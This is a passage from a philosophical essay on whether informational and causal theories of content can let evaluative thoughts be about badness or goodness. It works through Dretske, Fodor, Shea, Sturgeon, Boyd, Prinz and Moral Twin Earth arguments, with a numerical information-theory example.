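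Digitalization gives the informational view of evaluative content its best case. Suppose a person enters the same state whether she comes across cruelty, theft or a broken promise. The state keeps what the three share and discards what distinguishes them. If what they share is badness, the state seems to be related to badness in the way that the belief that something is an apple is related to being an apple.

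The view has difficulty with moral claims that are necessarily true. If cruelty is wrong in every possible case, then the probability that cruelty is wrong is 1 before any signal arrives, and by Dretske's definition no signal can carry the information that cruelty is wrong. Dretske restricted his account of knowledge to contingent facts, such as the fact that this thing is blue. So the view can apply directly to the thought that this beating is wrong, but not to the thought that cruelty is wrong. A defender can answer that a concept acquires its content in particular cases and keeps that content in general thoughts, as the concept of blue does.

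### A hundred situations

A numerical example can illustrate the claim that a state can carry more information about value than about any of its grounds. Imagine 100 situations, 40 of them bad, in a simplified world where a situation is bad exactly when it involves pain, theft or a broken promise. A feature in a neural network is active in 36 of the 40 bad situations and 6 of the other 60. Twenty of the bad situations involve pain, and the feature is active in 19 of them.

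| Situations | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Not bad | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| With pain | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Without pain | 23 | 57 | 80 |

By Dretske's definition, this feature never carries the information that a situation is bad, because the probability of badness given that it has fired is 36/42, or about 0.86, and he requires 1. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, thinks this requirement is a mistake. Dretske defends it by arguing that you can't know a ball is red just because someone drew it from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. He lets us ignore some possibilities, such as the spring in a voltmeter suddenly behaving like putty, but about one in seven of the feature's firings are wrong, which is too many to ignore.

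Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, from which Dretske started, requires less. It defines the uncertainty about a question with two possible answers, whose probabilities are *p* and 1 − *p*, as H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), so that an even chance gives 1 bit. The information the feature carries about badness is the average reduction in uncertainty from looking at the feature. Before one looks at the feature, the probability that a situation is bad is 0.4, which gives 0.97 bits. If the feature fires, the probability is 0.86 and the uncertainty 0.59 bits. If it stays silent, the probability is 4/58, or about 0.07, and the uncertainty 0.36 bits. The average uncertainty after looking is therefore 0.42 × 0.59 + 0.58 × 0.36, or about 0.46 bits, so the feature carries 0.97 − 0.46 ≈ 0.51 bits about badness.

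The same calculation for pain starts from a probability of 0.2, which gives an uncertainty of 0.72 bits. The probability of pain is 19/42, or about 0.45, when the feature fires and 1/58 when it doesn't. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.49 bits, so the feature carries about 0.23 bits of information about pain, less than half of what it carries about badness.

These figures need some care because pain is rarer than badness, so there was less uncertainty about it to remove. By another natural measure pain comes out slightly ahead, since a firing makes pain 2.26 times as probable as it was and badness only 2.14 times. The better evidence that the feature does not merely respond to pain comes from the situations without pain, where it fires in 17 of the 20 that are bad and only 6 of the 60 that are not.

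So information can separate value from one of its grounds, but not from all of them together. The 40 situations that have the property "involves pain, theft or a broken promise" and the 60 that lack it are the same ones as before, so the feature also carries 0.51 bits of information about that property.

### Why no correlation can break the tie

This tie arises partly because the example includes only three kinds of bad thing. People count many other things as bad, and we can test whether the feature responds to them. Suppose that in several new situations someone humiliates a colleague, with no pain, theft or broken promise, and the feature fires in each of these. It now carries more information about badness than about the list of three. But it carries no more about badness than about a list of four that includes humiliation, and if we find a fifth kind of bad thing, we can add that too.

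The complete version of this list is Suikkanen's disjunctive property, the property of being D1 or D2 or ... or Dn, where each disjunct describes in full the natural properties of one possible good thing. We can construct a property D for bad things in the same way. Something is bad exactly when it has D, so for any state *r*, the situations in which *r* occurs and something is bad are the same as those in which *r* occurs and something has D. Therefore P(bad | *r*) = P(D | *r*), whatever probabilities we assign to the situations. Dretske's definition and Shannon's measure both depend only on such probabilities, so by either standard *r* carries the same information about D as about badness.

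Dretske thought that a state could often carry information about one of two properties that occur together without carrying information about the other. Suppose every sphere in some region happens to be plastic. A state that responds to a thing's shape carries the information that the thing is a sphere but not that it is plastic, because the state would also have occurred had the sphere been wooden. This works only because the spheres could have been wooden. Dretske accepts that if nothing could be F without being G, no signal can carry the information that something is F without carrying the information that it is G. By supervenience, nothing could be bad without having D or have D without being bad.

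A few non-naturalists, including Gideon Rosen, have questioned whether value supervenes on natural properties with the strongest kind of necessity. If the moral laws could have been different, there are possible worlds where something has D and is not bad. But this doesn't help the non-naturalist. If value is inert and only the moral laws differ, people in such a world have the same experiences and thoughts as we do, so their use of "bad" still follows D even though badness doesn't.

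The rival property need not be as unwieldy as D, which may seem too unwieldy for anybody's thoughts to be about. Suikkanen mentions that good things may all share some simpler natural property, such as maximizing pleasure. If classical utilitarians are right that an act is wrong exactly when some alternative would have produced more happiness, then wrongness is necessarily coextensive with a property that is easy to describe.

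Ties like this also arise where no value is involved. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, so a state that carries information about one of these properties carries it about the other. Yet it seems possible to respond to one and not the other. A machine could measure the angles of triangular metal plates and drop a plate into a bin when all three are equal. Elliott Sober used a device of roughly this kind to argue that such properties really are distinct, because only one of them makes the machine act. If causal role is what separates properties that always go together, an inert property cannot be separated from the properties that always accompany it.

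A non-naturalist might accept the tie. If a state is about whatever it carries information about, then thoughts of badness are about badness, as she wanted, and also about D. But she holds that these are two properties and that she has the first in mind when she denies that badness is natural. Her sentence "badness is not D" is true if her thought is about badness and false if it is about D. Unless something breaks the tie, it seems indeterminate whether her central thesis is true.

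### Dretske's and Fodor's refinements

Nobody thinks that a state is about everything it carries information about, and each of the main informational theories adds a condition to limit what a state is about. The two televisions show why such a condition is needed. The picture in the kitchen carries information about the set next door, but it is a picture of the newsreader in the studio. If wrongness is like the set next door, the natural conclusion is that the bystander's thought is about the blows and the cries rather than wrongness.

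Anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, because all squares are rectangles. The second piece of information is nested in the first. Dretske's own condition, proposed in his 1981 book, is that a state's content is the most specific piece of information it carries in digital form, the one in which all the others nest. In this example, that is the information that the figure is a square. In the case of value, the information that something is bad nests in the information that it has D, because everything with D is bad, but the information that it has D also nests in the information that it is bad. Neither is more specific than the other, so on a strict reading the state has no content. Dretske did not draw this consequence. A natural repair would be to count information that nests in both directions as a single piece,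 but that would not settle whether the state represents badness or D.

Dretske has another way to handle cases in which one piece of information accompanies another. A child who learns to recognize water meets only samples that contain oxygen, so all the signals she learns from carry the information that oxygen is present. Dretske argues that her concept is of water and not of oxygen because she will not respond if we show her rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. The information carried by the properties of the signal that cause her response fixes the concept. Again, the test needs a sample that has one property without the other, and nothing has D without being bad. The appeal to causes does not help either, because the same properties of the signal carry both the information that an act has D and the information that it is wrong.

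The doorbell case is harder for the non-naturalist. When someone presses the button, the sound carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone has pressed the button, yet we hear the bell and not the button. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a post on a philosophy blog, treats this as one of the harder problems for Dretske. His solution is that the sound carries information about the button only by way of the connection between the button and the bell, whereas the information about the bell does not depend on that connection. So the experience represents the bell in the primary way. It seems to follow that a moral perception represents base properties in the primary way, because it carries information about wrongness only by way of the connection between base properties and wrongness. Dretske meant this as an account of what we perceive, and he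 allowed that beliefs can reach further along the chain. But when he breaks a tie by asking what depends on what, the result favors base properties over value.

Jerry Fodor thought that Dretske had not explained error. Dretske says that a child who has learned what birds are and then calls an aeroplane a bird makes a mistake because her state acquired its content during the lessons, when it responded only to birds. Fodor objected that an aeroplane would have triggered the same state if one had flown past during a lesson. If so, the state carried information about birds-or-aeroplanes all along, and the child's later response was correct.

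His alternative, developed most fully in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), is asymmetric dependence. A thinker's symbol "dog" is about dogs if it is a law that dogs cause tokenings of it, and if anything else that causes tokenings does so only because dogs do. A fox at dusk sets off the symbol because it looks like a dog. Foxes would stop setting it off if dogs did, but dogs would still set it off if people learned to tell the two apart. Because the dependence runs only one way, applying "dog" to the fox is a mistake. The condition also gives a sensible result for a feature that is active both on accounts of wrongdoing and on a recorded message about a wrong number. If the recording activates the feature only because it shares the vocabulary of complaint with those accounts, and the accounts would activate it even if the recording did not, then its activation on the recording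 is an error.

The condition's implications for badness and D depend on whether laws must be causal. If a law is only a reliable connection, the condition doesn't decide between badness and D. To break the connection between badness and a state, we must imagine the state no longer occurring in bad situations. These are exactly the situations with D, so we can't break either connection without breaking the other. If laws must be causal, the condition excludes badness from the start, because there is no law that badness causes anything.

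Fodor also thought that the concepts water and H2O pick out the same property but differ in structure, since nobody can have the concept H2O without the concept of hydrogen. A non-naturalist could similarly point out that people can think of badness without the concepts that go into D, of which there may be infinitely many. But the simple concept of water is about the same property as the complex concept of H2O, so a simple concept need not be about a simple property.

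A better reply for the non-naturalist, when someone appeals to causes to break the tie, is that D may not be a cause either. The bystander is upset by this beating, with its particular blows and cries. It is doubtful that she is also upset by its being a beating of this kind *or* a theft of that kind *or* any of the countless other items on the list. If D causes nothing, the causal test excludes both candidates. The obvious remaining candidates are the particular grounds, but these are too narrow, since the feature fired in 17 situations that were bad but painless. Defenders of D will answer that scarlet things and crimson things both cause thoughts of red, although red covers a range of shades. But shades of red resemble each other, while a beating and a broken promise have no obvious natural resemblance.

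### Success and function

In Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a state carries "exploitable correlational information" about a condition if its occurrence changes the probability of the condition, and if this holds for a single reason. A state usually carries such information about many conditions. For Shea, it represents the one whose correlation with the state explains how the system performs its tasks. These tasks are outcomes that the system produces reliably and that natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival has helped to stabilize. Suppose a bird has a state that makes it avoid striped caterpillars, and the state correlates with both stripes and poison. Avoiding stripes helps the bird only because striped caterpillars are poisonous, so the state is about poison.

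If badness is inert, non-naturalists cannot appeal to it to meet Shea's requirement that a state correlate with different things for a single reason. A state that correlates with pain, theft and broken promises might seem to do so for three reasons unless something unites them. Non-naturalists can say that all three are bad, but inert badness does not explain why the state occurs in all three cases. That explanation would presumably mention upbringing, the anger of victims and the habits of a language community.

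The test of success counts against her more clearly. Suppose people who notice wrongs get on better with their neighbours and keep the habit for that reason. The habit is useful because victims retaliate and cheats lose their partners. Correlation with wrongness then helps only because wrongness is correlated with these natural facts, as stripes are with poison. She could try to describe the task in evaluative terms, so that children, for instance, receive praise for identifying what is wrong. Correlation with wrongness would then explain their success. But the adults who give the praise are themselves responding to natural properties, and their praise counts as feedback on wrongness only if their judgements are already about wrongness. She would still have to explain how the adults' judgements come to be about wrongness.

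Teleosemantics also looks to what selection favoured in the past, and several philosophers have applied it to moral thought. Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, distinguishes two versions. On the input-based version, a state is about a condition if it has the function of indicating that condition. On the output-based version, a state is about the condition that had to hold for the systems that use the state to do their job, on the past occasions that explain why the state survived. For example, a certain state in a toad's brain makes it snap its tongue to the left. These snaps have fed toads only when there was food on the left, so on the output-based version the state is about food on the left.

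To apply either version, Sinclair needs to know what moral judgements are for. He assumes that they are an evolutionary adaptation and proposes that their function is to coordinate behaviour. Animals that groom each other to remove parasites all do better than animals that do not, but they have to settle on how long to groom. Ten minutes a day leaves the group more mobile and better able to escape predators, while two hours removes more parasites, and different members would prefer different arrangements. Natural selection can fix a pattern like this over generations, but creatures who keep facing new problems need something quicker. Physical punishment is burdensome and takes time to work. Moral discussion lets people negotiate and show that they are ready to sanction one another without having to carry out the sanctions. On this account, the function of judging an act wrong is to produce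 a stable pattern in which nobody performs the act, everybody disapproves of it, and everybody disapproves of those who do not disapprove.

One consequence is that moral judgements have directive content, meaning that they represent how the world is to be made, as an instruction does. They may also describe something. A hen's food call directs her chicks to come and eat, and it also indicates that there is food, because the call has only worked when there was some. Sinclair argues that moral judgements combine both kinds of content, and that this directly vindicates neither expressivists nor their opponents, though it leaves the opponents with more to explain. Bergman (2021), in *Bargaining and descriptive content*, replies to Sinclair that teleosemantics is unlikely to provide descriptive content for moral judgements.

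Even if Sinclair is right, condemnations of an act would not describe inert wrongness. For them to serve their function, some condition must have held in the past, and the obvious candidate is that a general refusal to perform the act left people better off. "Better off" here means having more descendants or more satisfied desires, which are both natural matters. Werner bases his objection to teleosemantics as a theory for non-naturalists on this point. He adds that a reply modelled on third-factor explanations would not help, because it would show only that two properties occur together.

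Werner concedes that selection could have favoured a concept of addition, which leaves the non-naturalist some room. But addition helps explain why creatures who could add did better, since someone who thinks that three wolves and two wolves make four will underestimate the danger. The non-naturalist would have to show, similarly, that people who recognized wrongs did better because the acts were wrong, and not just because the acts were painful or provoked revenge. Someone who agrees with Harman that wrongness explains nothing we observe cannot make that claim.

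An informational theorist who accepts that value is causally inert therefore needs something other than causes or what explains success to settle whether "bad" refers to badness or to D, which is necessarily coextensive with it. Suikkanen thinks reference magnetism can settle this, because badness marks a deeper similarity than D. A naturalist who agrees with Jackson that necessarily coextensive properties are identical doesn't face this choice, since she takes badness and D to be one property. But she has to explain which of the many natural properties on the causal chains leading to any use of "bad" the word refers to.

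## The naturalist reply: value is among the causes

Naturalists reject Inertness, the claim that evaluative properties have no effects, and keep the causal theory of content. If wrongness is a natural property, it can cause the thoughts people express with "wrong", and those thoughts can be about it in the same way that thoughts of fire are about fire. A naturalist then needs to give a reason to believe that wrongness has effects and say which natural property it is. The second task has proved harder, because many natural properties help cause any use of an evaluative word.

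### Sturgeon's test

Nicholas Sturgeon, who defended naturalism against Harman, proposed a test for whether an assumption helps to explain a fact (quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, 2009). If the assumption is completely irrelevant, the fact would have held even if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon grants for the sake of argument that there are moral facts and asks whether any of them is relevant by this test. Hitler was morally depraved, and if he had not been, he would not have ordered the Holocaust, so his depravity is relevant to explaining why he did.

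The burning cat case also passes the test, if we imagine the right alternative. Harman asks us to suppose that the act is not wrong while everything you see stays the same. But as the course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explain, Sturgeon thinks the act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. If it had not been wrong, the children would have been doing something else, such as petting the cat, and you would not have thought that wrong. It is harder for Sturgeon to deal with the case where the children burn one cat to rescue five others, which he has to say is too remote to matter.

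The same notes suggest that Harman would explain Hitler's actions by what Hitler wanted, without mentioning depravity. Sturgeon can answer that depravity partly consists in having such wants, just as a driver's recklessness partly consists in her willingness to overtake on bends. Explaining Hitler's actions by his wants therefore does not make his depravity irrelevant to them.

A more serious problem is that an inert property can pass the test if it always accompanies a property that has effects. Suppose wrongness has no effects but supervenes on natural properties. Had the act not been wrong, some natural fact about it would have been different, and that difference could have changed what you thought. Wielenberg, who thinks value is inert, can therefore accept everything Sturgeon says about what would have happened.

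### Explaining without producing

In *Program Explanation*, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that a property can be causally relevant to an effect without being causally efficacious in producing it. Suppose the water in a sealed flask boils and the glass cracks. A particular molecule broke a bond in the glass by striking it hard enough. The temperature of the water struck nothing, but it explains the crack because it ensured that some molecule or other would strike hard enough to break a bond. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation because a computer program similarly ensures a result without itself carrying out the electrical processes that produce it.

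Pettit defines the relation more exactly in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*. A higher-level property programs for an effect if the lower-level property that actually realizes it brings about the effect and any other possible realizer would have done so too. Christian List and Peter Menzies prefer the notion of difference-making, which also requires that the absence of the higher-level property program for the absence of the effect. Pettit thinks his simpler condition is enough to answer the worry that lower-level causes make higher-level properties causally irrelevant.

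Sturgeon's examples do not all meet the condition. Hitler's depravity consisted in particular hatreds and ambitions, and a man depraved in some other way might have robbed banks. So his depravity programs at most for his doing something terrible. Midshipman Woodworth comes closer, another of Sturgeon's examples in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022). Woodworth was in charge of rescuing the Donner Party, settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada, and he failed them. The historian Bernard DeVoto explained this by saying that Woodworth was no good. A man can be no good through cowardice, idleness or vanity, and any of these would probably have kept him from reaching the settlers.

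An act's wrongness programs for a bystander's belief that it is wrong only if she would still have had the belief if the act had been wrong in any other way. A very good judge meets this demanding condition, but someone who notices violence and misses fraud does not. If we relax the causal theory to let a state be about a property that programs for its tokenings, the good judge's thoughts are more plausibly about wrongness than the other person's.

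The non-naturalist can say all this as well. Temperature in the example exerts no force, and a critic might conclude that it is as inert as Moore's goodness and that we learn from it only that some suitable molecule was present. If inert wrongness supervenes on natural properties, we likewise learn from its presence that some suitable ground was present. Sinclair, in a separate paper on moral explanations, treats them as program explanations and argues that they cannot settle the debate between expressivists and their opponents. They don't seem able to settle the debate between naturalists and non-naturalists either, so Jackson needs his further claim that necessarily coextensive properties are identical.

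### If value has effects, must it be natural?

Sturgeon thought the apparent effects of value were the best evidence for naturalism. As Baysan sets out his argument, moral properties play causal roles in the natural world, and any property that does so is natural, so moral properties are natural. Baysan's example is the British Post Office, which for two decades pursued hundreds of its branch managers for theft and fraud because its accounting software was faulty. When the story became widely known, the public was outraged, and we would readily say that the injustice caused the outrage.

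The second premise rests on an argument about competing causes. The principle of causal closure, extended from physical events to natural ones, implies that some natural facts were enough to cause the outrage. If the injustice were something beyond those facts, the outrage would have had two separate causes, as when two marksmen shoot a man dead at the same moment. That happens occasionally, but it is hard to believe that it happens every time value has an effect. It is simpler to suppose that the injustice is one of the natural causes.

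Baysan objects that this reasoning works against the naturalist too. Injustice is surely not a property of basic physics, even if it is natural, and the movements of an outraged crowd have sufficient physical causes. If a sufficient cause excludes every other, these physical causes exclude injustice. A naturalist will want to reply that the injustice and the physical facts do not compete. Following Karen Bennett, Baysan explains that the naturalist can say this because two causes compete only if each could have occurred without the other. If Amy and Barny both shoot Casey, Casey would still have died had only Amy fired. But the Post Office's conduct could not have had all its natural features without being unjust, so there is no fact about what the public would have felt if it had.

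This answer defends the first premise but weakens the second. Many non-naturalists accept supervenience, so they can also say that injustice does not compete with the physical causes of outrage. Injustice could then have effects without being natural. Baysan adds that removing an obstacle to moral causation does not show that moral causation occurs, and he suggests that moral properties explain some things without causing them. The injustice of the Post Office's conduct explains why outrage was a *fitting* response and why the Post Office owes its victims compensation. A non-naturalist can accept these explanations, but a causal theorist of content needs to explain why people's thoughts occurred, and the explanation of why outrage was fitting would be just as good if nobody had felt any.

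Graham Oddie defends a position that Baysan's argument leaves open. In *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005), he argues that value does not depend on minds or reduce to natural properties, yet is part of the causal order. He treats desires as experiences of value, in which the thing wanted seems good. Such experiences are poor evidence about value if value cannot affect them. Oddie thus keeps both Connection and Evaluative content without becoming a naturalist. In *Moral explanation* (2007), Majors also urges non-naturalists to remain open to the possibility that moral properties play a causal role.

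An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo gives some support to this kind of view. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet tile. The tile's redness seems a better candidate for the cause than its scarletness, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. Similarly, if a person admires good acts of every sort, perhaps she admires a friend's act because it is good and not because of its particular generosity. The comparison is weaker than Oddie needs, because being scarlet is simply one way of being red, whereas on his view goodness is something more than the generosity. He must also explain why the cause is goodness and not D, the enormous disjunctive property that always accompanies it.

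### Boyd's cluster

Most philosophers who think that value has effects identify it with a natural property. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd makes the best-known proposal about which property it is. He starts from a causal theory of reference that differs from the usual one, developed by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On their theory, somebody introduces a word by applying it to samples, and later speakers inherit its reference through a chain of communication. If "ought" worked this way, our ancestors could not at first have been wrong about what they ought to do, just as parents cannot be wrong about which child they are naming.

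Boyd avoids this implication because he denies that a word's first uses fix what it refers to. Roughly, he holds that a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. The mechanisms include ways of recognizing easy cases, the transmission of roughly correct beliefs, and deference to people who know more. Boyd says that the property then "regulates" the use of the word. Because reference depends on this tendency, a word can still refer to the property when people sometimes misapply it. This makes error easier to explain than it is on a theory where a state is about whatever triggers it.

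Boyd's account of goodness starts from health. A healthy person tends to have properties such as strength, good digestion and resistance to disease. These occur together because some promote others and because mechanisms in the body maintain them. Boyd calls such a group a homeostatic property cluster. There is no list of conditions that every healthy person meets, and some people are neither clearly healthy nor clearly unhealthy, but health still has effects and doctors can study it. Boyd thinks biological species are like this too.

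Boyd suggests that moral goodness is a cluster of the things that satisfy important human needs, together with the mechanisms that hold them together. The needs probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation these goods support each other, and mutual respect, political democracy and access to education help to sustain them all. Actions and policies are good to the extent that they foster the goods or these mechanisms. Boyd compares balancing the goods to designing a car. Economy, performance, comfort and durability can conflict, but a good designer finds ways to improve some without ruining the others.

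Goodness of this kind could regulate how people use "good", because they live with the results of what they praise. Boyd describes social changes as naturally occurring experiments. People could not appreciate the part democracy plays in human well-being until some limited democracies existed, and he thinks these democracies also helped people see how deeply wrong slavery was.

The cluster could also supply the natural resemblance that a beating and a broken promise seemed to lack. For Boyd, they might be alike because both make it harder for people to trust one another and cooperate. Their similarity would then be causal, like that between two different poisons.

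Moore's open question argument does not threaten Boyd's view. As Moore's critics argued, a person can wonder whether water is H2O even though it is. In the same way, a person can wonder whether fostering the cluster is good even if goodness is nothing more than that. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, point out that naturalists can also explain supervenience, for instance by saying that value is a natural property, whereas non-naturalists treat supervenience as a brute fact.

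### Fear and danger

Jesse Prinz's theory of emotion, in *Gut Reactions* (2004), gives a more detailed example of how a state could represent something evaluative by natural means. Suppose a walker comes across a snake, and her heart races, her muscles tense and her breathing changes. Prinz holds, as William James did, that her fear is her perception of these bodily changes. Critics of James objected that a perception of a racing heart would be about the heart, whereas fear seems to be about what threatens us.

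Prinz replies by applying Dretske's theory of content, on which a state represents what it has the function of detecting. A state can detect one thing by responding to another. A smoke alarm responds to particles in its chamber, but we install it to detect fires. Fear responds to changes in the body, but those changes are produced by snakes, cliffs and charging bulls, all of which are dangerous. We have the capacity for fear because it helped our ancestors deal with dangers. So fear represents danger, and a walker who is frightened by a coil of rope mistakenly represents it as dangerous.

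Danger is a plausible example of a natural property with an evaluative side. A thing is dangerous to a creature if it is likely to harm that creature, whether or not the creature fears it. A cliff's danger need not be a separate cause from its height. It can explain a walker's fear in the way that temperature explains the cracked flask, since most other dangers she might have noticed would also have frightened her. Prinz also allows emotions to acquire new contents through learning. For instance, joy becomes Schadenfreude when other people's misfortunes come to trigger it.

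One objection is that danger is evaluative only if harm is. If harm means injury or death, then fear represents something a biologist could describe, and it is not obvious why representing it counts as representing value. If harm means what is bad for the creature, the theorist still has to explain badness. A second objection is that fear may also represent its object as *meriting* fear. Someone may agree that a climb is dangerous but deny that it merits fear. If fear does have this further content, Prinz has explained only how it represents danger.

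Prinz's treatment of morality shows how hard it is to extend the example. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) he ties wrongness to the emotions of disapproval that people are disposed to feel. This places wrongness in the natural world, but makes it depend on people's attitudes in a way that danger does not. A cliff would kill a walker who had no fear of it, so we can at least partly say what fear is for. It is much less clear what would happen to people who failed to disapprove of wrongs, unless we describe the results in terms of retaliation and lost trust. Boyd would accept that description and use the cluster to explain what unites the results.

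### Moral Twin Earth

The most influential objection to Boyd adapts a thought experiment of Putnam's. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. The inhabitants call it "water". Most philosophers agree that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, so if we say "water is H2O" and they say "water is not H2O", we aren't contradicting each other.

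Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons imagine Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "good" and "right" to evaluate actions, are normally disposed to act on those evaluations, and treat them as especially important in deciding what to do. But suppose our use of these words is regulated by a consequentialist property, such as maximizing happiness, and theirs by a deontological one, such as conforming to a rule that everyone could follow. On Boyd's theory, "good" should then refer to different things on the two planets, as "water" does on Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth. So if we call killing one person to save several "good" and they call it "not good", we should be talking past each other. Horgan and Timmons think it is obvious that we would be disagreeing.

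Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, denies that disagreement requires words with the same meaning. At a party, I point out Phil and say that the man drinking a martini is over six feet tall, but Phil has water in his glass. You say that Phil is not over six feet tall. We disagree about Phil's height, although the phrase I used strictly describes somebody else. This shows that people whose words differ in meaning can disagree when each knows what the other intends to talk about. But the case works because we are both looking at Phil. Geirsson's reply to Horgan and Timmons needs something equally available for people on both planets to have in mind. He thinks that Boyd's kind of realism fails for other reasons.

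Janice Dowell questions whether our reactions to the case are evidence of anything. She argues that they would be evidence only if competence with English moral words included knowing which similarities to our words would make the words of a hypothetical language mean the same. On her view, competence requires only the ability to use the words to coordinate, communicate and collect information. Mark van Roojen replies that translators judge what foreign words mean without relying on competence in this sense. Dowell could fairly say that this is a matter for field linguists, but that would leave the question open rather than settle it in Boyd's favour.

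A reply closer to Boyd's own theory appeals to the requirement that our use of a word lead us towards the truth about what it refers to. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, asks what happens as the two communities go on reasoning. If their views converge, the same property probably regulated both uses all along, and Boyd can accept that they were disagreeing. Even a badly mistaken community can be talking about the same thing, as Boyd thinks Newtonians were when they talked about mass. If the communities do not converge, even without bias, at most one of them is approaching the truth about goodness. Väyrynen argues that they must then differ in the role they give the word, the accuracy of their initial beliefs, or the reliability of their methods. Once we specify any of these differences, it is no longer clear that "good" means the same to both.

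This is a good answer to anyone whose intuition depended on leaving the details vague, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that the practical role of "good" alone determines its meaning. She can imagine two peoples who reason equally carefully from different starting points and never agree, and she will still say that they disagree about what is good.

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson accept the intuition that speakers on Earth and Moral Twin Earth genuinely disagree, and they change the theory of reference to allow for it. They describe a simple theory on which a word refers to whatever property has the highest total score for fit with the way people use the word and for how fundamental a similarity it marks. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that maximizing happiness scores 9 for fit on Earth but 2 for fundamentality, giving 11. A third property scores only 6 for fit on either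 planet but 8 for fundamentality, giving 14. If the deontological property totals no more than 11 on Moral Twin Earth, "good" refers to the third property on both planets and the disagreement is genuine. This theory uses reference magnetism, so causes alone no longer determine what a word refers to.

### A thinker who changes planets

Dowell's and Geirsson's replies concern disagreement between speakers. Hambly (2024), in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, constructs a case with only one speaker. It draws on a case of Paul Boghossian's in which someone moves from Earth to Twin Earth without knowing it. The traveller eventually has two concepts that he expresses with "water". He thinks of H2O when he remembers his old home and of XYZ when he looks at the lake in front of him. If he concludes that there is water in both places, he makes a logical mistake that he could not have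 detected by reflection.

In Hambly's version, Simon moves from Earth to a planet where a different property regulates the use of "ought". He observes that James has just done what he ought to do and remembers that John, back on Earth, once did what he ought to do. He concludes that James and John have each, at least once, done what they ought to do. If different causes have given Simon two concepts, his reasoning depends on an ambiguity. Hambly finds it highly plausible that there is no ambiguity, and therefore rejects the causal theory for normative concepts.

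It is less clear that the traveller in Boghossian's case reasons well, because we are used to the idea that what "water" refers to depends on what is in the lakes. If our lakes had turned out to contain XYZ, "water" would have referred to XYZ. But nobody seems to need to find out which planet she is on to know what she means by "ought".

One might object that Simon would notice how differently his new neighbours apply "ought". Hambly answers that people on Earth notice such differences all the time without concluding that others have a different concept. This seems right, and naturalists can hardly disagree, since they count it in favour of Boyd's theory that people with very different moral views can be talking about the same thing.

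A better reply for the causal theorist is to deny that Simon has two concepts. Hambly notes that philosophers dispute whether people who move between planets end up with two. Perhaps Simon brings one concept with him, and two properties regulate it after the move. His argument is then free of ambiguity, though it becomes uncertain what it is about. Boyd allows something similar for communities whose views develop towards incommensurable versions of human flourishing, where "good" might partly refer to each. But then moving house can make a person's moral thoughts less definite without his noticing, which is not much easier to believe.

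Dunaway and McPherson's theory would also help if one sufficiently fundamental property attracted both uses of "ought". Hambly doubts that there is such a property for a causal theorist to rely on, and cites Michael Rubin's argument about the explanations Sturgeon hoped for. Suppose injustice explains social instability. A society that is just by Kant's standards and one that is just by a rule-utilitarian's are both unlikely to be grossly unequal, so the explanation works equally well whichever property justice is. If so, we can't learn from its success which property is more fundamental or which one people mean.

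### Too many links in the chain

Suikkanen raises a problem for causal theories that does not depend on Twin Earth cases. Suppose that human flourishing, in Boyd's sense, regulates the use of "good", but only indirectly. A friend visits a patient in hospital, the patient smiles, and a nurse who sees the smile calls the visit good. A town opens a library, a newspaper describes the crowd at its doors, and a reader calls the library good. We can define a contrived property as being a smile in the first case, or a newspaper report in the second, and so on for every case in which flourishing leads somebody to use the word. Something with this property is in every one of the causal chains. If flourishing is the referent of "good" because it is in those chains, the contrived property has an equal claim to be the referent.

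Philosophers call this the qua-problem, because the question is *as what* a thing that causes a use of a word is the word's referent. It differs from the problem about badness and D because neither of those occurs without the other, whereas the smile and the friend's visit are plainly different things. But a theory that mentions only causes gives no reason to prefer one link in the causal chain to another, and anyone can construct as many rivals as she likes by choosing different links.

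Boyd could reply that his theory requires more than a place in the causal chain. Flourishing explains why people's beliefs about what is good improve, and the property of being a smile or a newspaper report or one of countless other things does not. Suikkanen considers this reply and a similar one for teleosemantics, on which the contrived property does not explain why evolution favoured the systems that use the state. He asks why the contrived property explains these things less well, given that it is present whenever flourishing has its effect. The answer seems to be that it is contrived, while flourishing marks a real similarity between the cases. That is a reason to prefer flourishing, but Suikkanen argues that it is a reference magnetist's reason and not a causal one.

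The problem arises for "gold" as much as for "good", so it is not a special objection to naturalism about value. But it does weaken one argument for naturalism, because if naturalists must add a non-causal principle to settle what evaluative words refer to, they cannot dismiss non-naturalists merely for relying on one. A naturalist can still reply that she applies the principle to a short list of candidates picked out by causal relations, and that causally inert goodness is not on that list. Suikkanen thinks goodness can attract reference without being on the list, because the attraction is not causal.

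### What "good" loses

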